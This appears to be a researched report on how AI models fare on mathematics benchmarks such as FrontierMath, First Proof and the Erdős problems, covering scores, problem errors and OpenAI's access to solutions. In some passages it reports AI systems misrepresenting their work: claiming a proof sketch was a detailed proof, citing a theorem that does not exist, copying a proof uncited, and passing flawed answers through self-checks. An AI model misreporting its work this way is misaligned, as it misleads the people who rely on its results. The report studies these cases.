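Epoch AI built FrontierMath to avoid the contamination that follows a contest's publication. Mathematicians write original problems for the benchmark, and Epoch keeps most of them unpublished. Epoch and more than 60 mathematicians released it on 7 November 2024, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Terence Tao, who saw some of the harder problems, called them extremely difficult and guessed that AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years.

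The first 300 problems fall into three tiers. Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, though solvers may need more advanced tools. Tier 2 is at graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory questions doctoral students meet early in their research. In July 2025 Epoch added 50 harder problems as Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each condensing a few weeks of research into one question. Scientific American reports that few people in the world could write such questions. Contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement.

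According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model taking the test can reason at length and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each, within a limit of a million tokens. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, typically a large whole number or a complicated exact expression. Only this final answer is graded, with one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else.

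### A sample problem

One of the few problems that Epoch has made public concerns a polynomial p(x) of degree 19. The pairs of complex numbers x and y for which p(x) = p(y) form a curve, which always includes the line x = y. For most polynomials, the rest of the curve is a single piece. The problem is to find a polynomial whose curve has at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must have real coefficients and only odd powers of x, with coefficient 1 for x¹⁹ and −19 for x. The answer is p(19).

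The obvious candidate, x¹⁹, gives 19 pieces, but they are all straight lines. A better one is a version of the Chebyshev polynomials, a family that many mathematics students meet through trigonometry. It satisfies

p(t + 1/t) = t¹⁹ + 1/t¹⁹

for every t other than zero. Now multiply t by a number ω for which ω¹⁹ = 1. The right-hand side doesn't change, so x = t + 1/t and y = ωt + 1/(ωt) always satisfy p(x) = p(y). There are 19 such values of ω. The value 1 gives the line x = y, and the other 18 form nine pairs, ω and 1/ω, with each pair giving one curved piece. That makes ten pieces in all.

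This polynomial also has the required coefficients. In the list 2, 19, 359, 6,802 and so on, each number after the first two is 19 times the previous number minus the number before that. The twentieth number is p(19), and the answer is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

Nobody could guess that number blindly, but a solver who thinks of Chebyshev polynomials can reach it without proving that no other polynomial qualifies. That proof takes some theory of permutation groups. A proof grader would require it, but FrontierMath's automatic check cannot test for it.

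### Scores from November 2024 to September 2026

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best model at launch | Under 2% | – | Epoch |
| December 2024 | o3, as announced | Just over 25% | – | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | About 10% | – | Epoch |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6.3% | Epoch |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | Epoch |
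| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Epoch |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Epoch |
| June 2026, corrected problems | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Epoch |
| September 2026, corrected problems | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | OpenAI |

OpenAI's and Epoch's differing scores for o3 caused an argument. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored 25% in OpenAI's demonstration, at a time when GPT-4 and Gemini scored under 2%. When OpenAI released o3 four months later, Epoch measured its score at about 10%. The released model scored below the smaller o3-mini and o4-mini, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025).

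OpenAI had also reported a higher score than Epoch for o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, gives OpenAI's figure as over 32% and Epoch's as 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems while Epoch used 290. Any of these could have a large effect on the score, and outsiders could not check which did. The 10% figure for o3 is the better estimate of what the public could get from the model at the time.

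Early scores on Tier 4 were low. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports that o4-mini, the best model that July, scored 6.3%, and that several other leading models scored zero. A score of 6.3% is three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. 量子位 puts the best score at launch at about 5%.

Human scores are harder to estimate. Epoch AI ran a competition in which teams at MIT tried a small selection of problems, and o4-mini solved only problems that at least one team had also solved. Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* estimates a human baseline of 30% to 50%, but cautions that the teams had too few specialists in the subjects tested. By early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had reached the top of that range, though no single person would know enough to attempt every problem.

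In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch counts a problem as solved if any model has solved it in any run, so saturation doesn't require a perfect score from one model. Astra's score of 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%, corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

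While testing its models on FrontierMath, OpenAI found more mistakes than expected. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems and asked mathematicians to check those problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch published a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

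Epoch had expected far fewer errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the original estimate of the error rate at 7% and used 10% as a cautious figure. An earlier correction shows how an error could lower a good solver's score. Several models had correctly answered one public problem as worded, but the wording was wrong and Epoch's answer key was for a different question.

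All models scored higher on the corrected problems, but their ranking stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The table above therefore exaggerates how fast models improved in the first half of 2026. Of the 50 original Tier 4 problems, 19 were faulty, which leaves about 30 sound ones among the 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48. If it was marked wrong on every faulty problem, it solved about 60% of the sound ones. The corrections could then account for nearly half of the apparent jump from its 38% on the original problems to Claude Fable 5's 88% on the corrected ones.

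The errors also undermine the October 2025 forecast. Epoch had run GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3. A single run solved 29% of the problems on average, and the 32 runs together solved 46%, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Including all of Epoch's other runs, across all models, brought the total to 57%. Epoch estimated that the total would stay under 70% however many runs were added.

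But 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers turned out to be faulty, so only 57% were sound. The two figures match partly by luck, since a solver can sometimes reach the official answer to a badly worded question. Still, the faulty problems probably caused much of the ceiling that Epoch had attributed to the models.

A review that starts with AI models could also favour them, for instance by deleting problems they can't solve. Deletion alone can't explain the final result. If Epoch had kept all seven deleted Tier 4 problems and Astra had failed them all, Astra would still have solved 40 of 48, or 83%. Mistaken corrections are harder to rule out, although mathematicians made the final decisions.

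### OpenAI's access to problems and solutions

The best-known objection to FrontierMath is that OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the arrangement. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. It can see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to about 50 held-out problems. Epoch may test any company's models but needs OpenAI's written permission to share problems with anyone else.

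Most of this was unknown when the benchmark came out. The contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name it as the funder, and that permission came only shortly before the o3 announcement in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew wider attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized. He described the held-out set as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch later stated that OpenAI would get those questions without the solutions.

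OpenAI's promise about how it would use the material was verbal, and people discussing the post wanted it in writing. A company with the solutions could train a model on them directly, which would turn the benchmark into a test of verbatim recall. More subtly, it could choose practice problems on the same topics. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI did either, but nobody outside the company could check at the time of the o3 announcement, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, acknowledged this. The Decoder quotes him as saying that he believed OpenAI's figure but could not vouch for it before a test on held-out problems.

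Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to all 290 private questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch held back both for the other 20.

| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
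| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in at least one of two runs | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |

The gap in the first row is in the direction that cheating would produce, but chance alone would give a gap that large about one time in six. In the second row, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI had never received. Chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time, so the held-out problems probably just happened to suit the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports earlier results for GPT-5 Pro that differ in the same direction.

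With so few held-out problems, these comparisons could miss a modest advantage, but they do rule out stored solutions as the main source of OpenAI's scores. Even on the least favourable reading of the first row, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 without access to the answers. The Tier 4 comparison is cleaner because OpenAI does not have the held-out questions, so it could not have paid someone to solve them.

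Results from other laboratories are stronger evidence against the objection. In October 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think matched GPT-5's 29% on Tiers 1–3 and solved one fewer Tier 4 problem than GPT-5 Pro. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the benchmark. Neither Google nor Anthropic had the solutions, because OpenAI's access was exclusive. 量子位 later gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on Tier 4, or 37 of 41 problems. If access helped Astra, it would have to account for a lead of only three problems.

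Although the problems are unpublished, people at AI companies could still see the questions. To test a commercial model, Epoch has to send the questions to a server, which often belongs to the model's developer. For data security, it ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers. But Epoch does not send the answers with the questions, and a model can't learn a solution from a question alone unless someone works it out first.

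### Guesses, calculation and insight

The other main objection is that a model can get the right number without understanding why it is right. Epoch puts the expected score from blind guessing at about zero, and the sample problem shows why. Informed guessing, already a weakness of AIME scores, is a more serious worry here because models can run programs. Each program can run for only 30 seconds, which rules out the longest brute-force searches but leaves plenty of time to calculate small cases.

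In 2025 Epoch asked 14 mathematicians to read o3-mini's raw reasoning traces, which OpenAI normally withholds, for 29 FrontierMath problems. The mathematicians were impressed by how much the model knew. It used relevant results from specialized fields even when the question did not mention them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply remembered answers. But they saw little creativity and found its reasoning loose. It tended to rely on conjectures based on intuition or a few calculations, where a mathematician would try to prove them.

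That description fits template retrieval better than verbatim recall, with informed guessing where the template was not enough. The maze experiments in *Beyond Semantics* give some reason for caution, because a trace does not necessarily record how a model reached its answer. This caution applies more to what the traces omit than to what they contain, since a model that correctly uses an obscure theorem in its trace to calculate the answer evidently had that theorem available.

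Epoch also gives each problem separate ratings, including one for the background knowledge it needs and one for creativity, measured by how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, according to Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* attributes that model's record to deep background knowledge and precise calculation. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes xAI's model as very good at "grinding out" solutions to contest problems. So the gains of 2025 came largely from greater knowledge and fewer mistakes.

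Making fewer errors per step can raise a model's score sharply. Naskręcki, who wrote one of the Tier 4 problems, analysed eleven attempts at it. The solution takes seven conceptual steps, and only one attempt reached the correct answer, although together the attempts covered most of the solution. If we assume, as a simplification, that a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right, a success rate of one in eleven implies about a 71% chance per step (0.71⁷ ≈ 0.09). At 95% per step, the model would solve the whole problem about 70% of the time. A model could therefore go from nearly always failing such a problem to usually solving it without gaining any new kind of idea.

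Other models avoided the intended difficulty. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems, all by relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that cut out much of the work. Epoch allows models with a search tool to look up papers, as a researcher would. Using the right forgotten paper takes real skill, but this solution is also the clearest case of template retrieval in the benchmark.

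Search tools also gave a measurable advantage in the October 2025 runs. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in those runs with web search, solved 14 problems in Tiers 1–3 that no other model had solved. Epoch says that a model cannot simply look up the answer to any problem in the benchmark, but that some problems require adapting an obscure result.

The last Tier 4 problem to be solved seems to have been different. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote it, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. This is one author's view of one solution, but the score can't provide this kind of evidence because the automatic check would have given a shortcut the same point.

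Template retrieval can explain Astra's score only if suitable methods already existed for nearly all of the 41 problems, which specialists had built from their own research. That is a strong assumption, although the 2011 preprint shows that a specialist can be unaware that a method is already in print. The scores are little evidence about recombination, because every problem in Tiers 1–4 had already been solved by its author. Epoch keeps unsolved problems in a separate collection.

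## How research differs from contests, and trials on unpublished research questions

Olympiad organizers promise students that every problem has a solution that a good student can find within hours using school mathematics. FrontierMath goes well beyond school mathematics, but each of its problems also has a solution known in advance. Research mathematicians have no such assurance. This matters for the skeptics' claim because a solver who knows that a short solution exists can keep trying standard methods until one works.

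### What a contest leaves out

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own research before they publish the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) includes a question from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov that can be stated in terms of coins. Several coins each land heads with probability p, and their weights add up to 1, so the total weight of the coins that land heads is p on average. For which values of p is this total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights?

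School methods are enough for the larger values of p. With three coins of weight 1/3 and p between 1/3 and 1/2, one head is not enough, and the chance of at least two is 3p² − 2p³, which is less than p. With two coins of weight 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, both must land heads, and the chance of that is p², which is also less than p. So above 1/3 the inequality can hold only at p = 1/2 and p = 1.

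The question becomes extremely hard when p is below 1/3. Milojević and Sudakov could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it for all p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which mathematicians have only partly proved in almost 40 years. No contest committee would set such a question, and a solver cannot tell from its wording where the easy part stops.

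Researchers may also try to prove something that turns out to be false. Sucharit Sarkar and two co-authors defined a new geometric object and proved one property of it in about an hour. They then spent two or three hours trying to prove a stronger property before they found a counterexample.

Other research questions are easy to pose badly. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organizers, asked for a Markov chain, a process of random steps, with a particular long-run behaviour. A standard recipe produces such a chain for any long-run behaviour, so Williams had to add a condition to exclude that recipe. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof* that the best model answers in their own tests used it anyway.

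Researchers can't easily predict how long a problem will take. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four or five months in total on the work behind their question. Part of the time usually goes to searching the literature, where a single overlooked paper can settle the question. First Proof's organizers dropped one candidate question after a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

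Some proofs need concepts that the existing literature lacks. Abouzaid and colleagues give the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Before Perelman could find it, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a process by which they change shape. First Proof's organizers say they cannot yet test whether AI can do such work, so they test only whether it can prove a statement that someone else has formulated.

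### How the forecasts of 2025 fared

Among people, success in contests and in research often go together. According to Epoch AI, at least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, won IMO medals when young. But after two AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, several commentators warned against expecting them to do research.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not help any of the researchers there. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University quoted him in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, where she contrasted the nine-hour exam with research problems that can take nine years. Riehl found models reliable on standard topics but subtly wrong at the frontier of research. She asked them about idempotents,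 which are operations that have no further effect when repeated, and every model wrongly assumed that these behave the same way in certain infinite-dimensional settings as in ordinary ones. She would trust a model's proof only if she or a proof-checking program could verify it.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Ernest Davis and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By their count, an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996.

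Buzzard's comparison no longer applied about seven months later, when Tamara Kolda, who wrote one of the first First Proof questions, found a model's solution better than her own and planned to borrow from it. Riehl's complaint about subtle errors still held in the trials of 2026, though laboratories began to meet her condition. In August, for example, OpenAI released Lean proofs for ten results on open problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Davis and Marcus were wrong to call Schmidt's forecast fantasy, since an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. But Schmidt was right only if being a world-class mathematician doesn't require choosing questions or building theories.

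### Two early trials

In September 2025 Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi proposed the "Gödel Test" to check whether a model can prove simple conjectures that nobody has proved. They tested GPT-5 on five conjectures in combinatorial optimization, the study of choosing the best option from a huge but finite set. For each one, they gave the model one or two papers from which the question arose but did not show it their own conjecture.

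GPT-5 gave nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems. On one of these, it found a valid bound that refuted the researchers' conjecture. It failed on the fourth problem, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth, it proposed the algorithm the researchers had in mind but couldn't analyse it correctly. The failure on the fourth problem resembles what Sun and colleagues saw when a much smaller model had to combine two skills it had practised separately. But the test covered only five problems from one field, so this resemblance only hints that GPT-5 was limited to template retrieval.

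IMProofBench, from the same month, began with 39 private problems that mathematicians had written and reviewed. Models could search the web and use mathematical software. Each problem requires a proof, which experts grade, and includes related short-answer questions, which a program can grade. GPT-5 did best on the proofs, completely solving 22% of the problems. Grok 4 did best on the short answers, scoring 52%. As on the olympiads, final-answer scores overstated what the models could prove.

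### First Proof's open week in February 2026

In early February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions with encrypted proofs, each roughly five pages or less. Anyone could try the questions for about a week, until the organizers released the answers on 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one.

In the organizers' own tests, public models produced confident proofs for every question, but only those for Questions 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Unreleased systems did better:

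- OpenAI ran an internal model that was still in training. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that its proofs for Questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct.
- Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that most of the experts consulted accepted its answers to Questions 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, though they disagreed about Question 8.
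- A smaller group tried too. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, counted Questions 3 and 10 as "AI-solved", subject to an audit.

The two companies' lists together cover eight questions, but the Harvard Mathematics Department credits AI systems collectively with "at least six". The project had no formal grading, and some of the proofs were almost impossible to check. OpenAI first counted its answer to Question 2 as correct, then withdrew it. Aletheia produced two versions of its answer to Question 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a well-hidden fatal error in one of them.

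The other main dispute was about human help. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some questions. They acknowledged that this fell short of a controlled evaluation. Scientific American reported that the rules forbade human mathematical input, but the organizers later wrote they had not enforced any rules about how people used the questions. Feng and colleagues say that Aletheia worked without human intervention, so the dispute affects OpenAI's total more than Google's.

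Earlier partial results also weaken the evidence from the two questions that the public models solved. Question 9 extends a theorem that its author published in 2024, and a nearly identical proof was already available. For Question 10, Kolda found the main idea of the model's solution in an older preprint that the model had not cited. However, a related text online did not guarantee success. Martin Hairer had once posted a short sketch of the proof for Question 1 on his homepage, and one model found the sketch but just claimed that it was a detailed proof.

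### Controlled rounds in June and October

For the second round, the organizers ran every system themselves. Each system received ten new questions at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human input. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, with two or three reading each proof. A proof passed if it was correct or if its errors were easy enough to fix that a referee would not need to see the corrected version. The organizers admitted only publicly available models, which ruled out Aletheia, according to Wang (2026) in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*.

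They repeated the trial in October with longer proofs of up to 12 pages and deducted marks for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports the main results, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) adds the scores of MerLean and Siege.

| Round | System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
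| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | No scaffold | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | No scaffold | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | About $2,000 |

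ProofCouncil, a scaffold from the IMProofBench team, might have passed a seventh question in June, but repeated server errors left it without an answer. GPT-5.5 Pro passed that question on its own. Siege, Anthropic's entry, answered only five questions in October and got three right. A scaffold does not always help, since MerLean scored lower than GPT-6 Astra did without one.

In October, every question had a correct answer from at least one system. Kimi K3's result is the clearest sign that contest and research problems still differ for AI. This open model, running inside a scaffold, had solved formal versions of all six problems from the 2026 IMO. But every answer that Humanize submitted to First Proof contained major errors. The comparison isn't exact, because Lean could reject failed attempts at the olympiad problems, while the research questions required proofs in ordinary mathematical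 prose.

### Borrowed proofs and new ones

The referees' comments from June are better evidence about novelty than the totals. One question came from Richard Schwartz, who had worked on and off for about four years on an old conjecture about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist. He proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he changed the problem so that the strip consists of triangles that can stretch and shrink, so his theorem no longer applied. A solver would have to find a new proof or adapt the published one.

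Three systems passed, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of it line by line, with the same terms and even the same letters for labels, and never cited it. This is template retrieval at research level, but the task still required more than looking up a theorem. Princeton's system, for example, applied Schwartz's result directly to maps that the result does not cover.

A question about a randomly disturbed heat equation had a different outcome. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti wanted to show that the system has at most one statistical steady state. One term in the equation is so irregular that the classical methods seemed not to apply, so they used a newer technique, which took four or five weeks. ProofCouncil found a way to control the irregular term, after which a classical method did work. Its proof also established a stronger intermediate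 result than theirs. The three referees rated the proof essentially flawless and judged it novel, which counts against template retrieval. All the main tools were already in print, which is what we would expect if the recombination view were right.

Even a passing answer was not always complete. On Milojević and Sudakov's coin question, ProofCouncil proved the inequality when p is 1 divided by a whole number, and when p is 2 divided by a whole number of at least 6. The second result seems to be new. But the system missed the main idea in the human proof, a connection to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. Both proofs leave most values of p below 1/3 unsettled.

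The time a person needs to solve a problem is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can solve it. Larry Guth needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, to answer his question about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made much headway on it. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.5 Pro attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers a theorem that is not there, and which was essentially the statement it had to prove. Yet two systems gave essentially flawless answers to Greene and McCoy's question, which came out of months of work.

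Wang reports that Williams suggested another explanation, that the unsolved questions may be further from the published literature rather than harder. This fits both template retrieval and recombination, but like Marcus's "far enough", it comes with no way to measure the distance.

### What withheld proofs control, and how little ten questions can show

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao singled out First Proof as an independent assessment on genuinely novel mathematics. He has also criticized most of the evidence from open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarizes his criticisms: companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and rarely make clear how much people helped, and it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

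First Proof's later rounds deal with the first three problems, because the organizers chose the questions in advance, ran the systems and published every result. They only partly deal with the fourth, because although a complete proof that its author never released cannot be in the training data, a closely related proof can be, as with Schwartz's question.

Withheld proofs also make failures easier to interpret. An open problem may have no proof within anyone's reach, but a First Proof question has a proof of a few pages, so a failure means the model did not find a proof that exists. However, the organizers exclude any question without a short proof, so a short proof is guaranteed, as in a contest but not in research.

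Before the June round, the question authors tried their questions on several strong models, and the organizers kept ten that none of those models solved. This selection may also make the scores understate how often AI can prove an ordinary lemma of similar length.

The biggest weakness is the number of questions. A typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year, so each round has ten. OpenAI's models went from five correct answers in June to seven in October, a gain of 20 percentage points. The standard error of that gain is about 21 points:

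√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.21

Chance could easily produce such a gain, even if both sets of questions were equally hard. ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a larger but more loosely scored collection of 100 research-level questions with known answers, assembled by 49 mathematicians. Five models tried each question once, and 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty further runs by each of three models reduced that to 16, and three runs by each of two models that think for longer reduced it to two. A question counted as solved if any run succeeded, so the final figure of 98 combines many attempts, and a mathematician who asks one model once should expect a lower success rate.

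## Large sets of open problems, with success rates and answers already published

Lists of open problems are much longer than First Proof's sets of ten questions, and nobody guarantees that the problems on them have short proofs. If a laboratory gives a whole list to a model and publishes every outcome, the failures count as well as the successes.

Companies often don't report the problems their AI systems failed to solve. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems. By its account, no one had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade, and each solution had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

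Suppose a model can only apply standard methods, and that a standard method works on 2% of old open problems because nobody has tried it there. The model would solve about ten out of 500 such problems, but probably none out of ten. Ten announced solutions are very strong evidence that a model can do more than apply standard methods if the company tried ten problems, and hardly any evidence if it tried 500. Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements that leave out the number of problems tried "a numerator without a denominator".

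### The Erdős problems

The most used list collects questions by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers. He posed thousands of questions across many publications, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester launched the online list in 2023. Each problem has a page with its status and a discussion thread. On 31 October 2025 the list had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open".

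The problems vary widely in difficulty. Some have occupied specialists for decades, while others were forgotten until Bloom put them online. A problem listed as "open" may also have been solved already. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rough definition under which a problem is open if at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

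That definition explains an embarrassing episode in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found papers in which people had already solved them. Weil later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. One critic, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation".

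Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the same work accurately in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They list ten problems for which GPT-5 found a published solution, and ten more for which it found noteworthy published partial progress. This literature search was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved, but it is not evidence that a model can solve a new problem.

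### Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the research agent it later entered in First Proof, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia checked its own answers to narrow them down to a number that people could read, and mathematicians graded the rest.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that passed its own check | 212 |
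| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

More than two thirds of the graded answers were fundamentally flawed, even though they had passed Aletheia's check. Another 50 were valid proofs of something other than the intended problem. In some cases a small error in the website's wording, or in Erdős's own, had made the problem too easy. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia used the unintended one, since nobody had given it the site's conventions. Lean would not have caught these mistakes, because it checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives.

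For five of the 13 remaining problems, Aletheia found a published solution. For four others, it produced its own solution, but people later found an earlier one. Of the remaining four solutions, two answer only one part of a multi-part problem, and a third follows immediately from published results. None of the four would make a paper on its own, and some are at the level of a student exercise. The researchers consider only the solution to Problem 1051 even slightly non-trivial. Aletheia, another Gemini system and human mathematicians later generalized that solution into a research paper. The researchers think these problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

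Problem 397 gives an idea of how elementary an open problem can be. It concerns the middle numbers in the even rows of Pascal's triangle, which are 2, 6, 20, 70 and so on. Write B(n) for the nth of these. Erdős's question was whether a product of such numbers can equal a product of entirely different ones in only finitely many ways. One identity is enough to settle it:

B(a) × B(2a + 2) × B(c) = B(a + 1) × B(2a) × B(c + 1), where c = 8a² + 8a + 1

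For a = 2, this gives 6 × 924 × B(49) = 20 × 70 × B(50). Every larger whole number a gives another solution, so there are infinitely many. Checking the identity takes a few lines of algebra, since B(n + 1) is 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1) times B(n).

Aletheia solved this problem in December. GPT-5.2 Pro found the same counterexample in January, with help from Aristotle, a proof system made by the company Harmonic. People noticed only later that the question was a variant of a problem from the 2012 test that selected China's olympiad team.

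### Copying that nobody notices

The researchers read Aletheia's reasoning traces to check whether it had copied the four solutions that turned out to exist already. They found no sign that it had taken any of them directly from the literature, but it could have absorbed the ideas in training, from the original papers or from something that drew on them. They use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model reproduces published work without any indication of where it came from.

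The traces can't establish whether a model copied a solution, because a trace may not record how the model found its answer, as in the maze experiments. An earlier solution in the literature doesn't prove copying either. An AI system solved Problem 281 independently of the sweep, and people then found an older solution that used a different argument.

Human mathematicians also repeat one another's work, but Feng and colleagues say that this is very unusual for published results. They suggest that AI solutions to Erdős problems repeat earlier work so often because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention when a person found them. Their figures support this. The sweep once had nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell as they searched, again when they consulted outside experts, and again after they published. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal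 mathematics, still reports their earlier split of five new and eight already published, which their revised paper changes to four and nine.

### The solutions of January 2026 and the public record

According to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, 15 Erdős problems moved from open to solved in the weeks after Christmas, with AI credited in 11 of the solutions. Terence Tao counted eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress on its own and six more on which it had found and extended earlier research. He thought AI was well suited to the many obscure, often straightforward Erdős problems because it can try them all.

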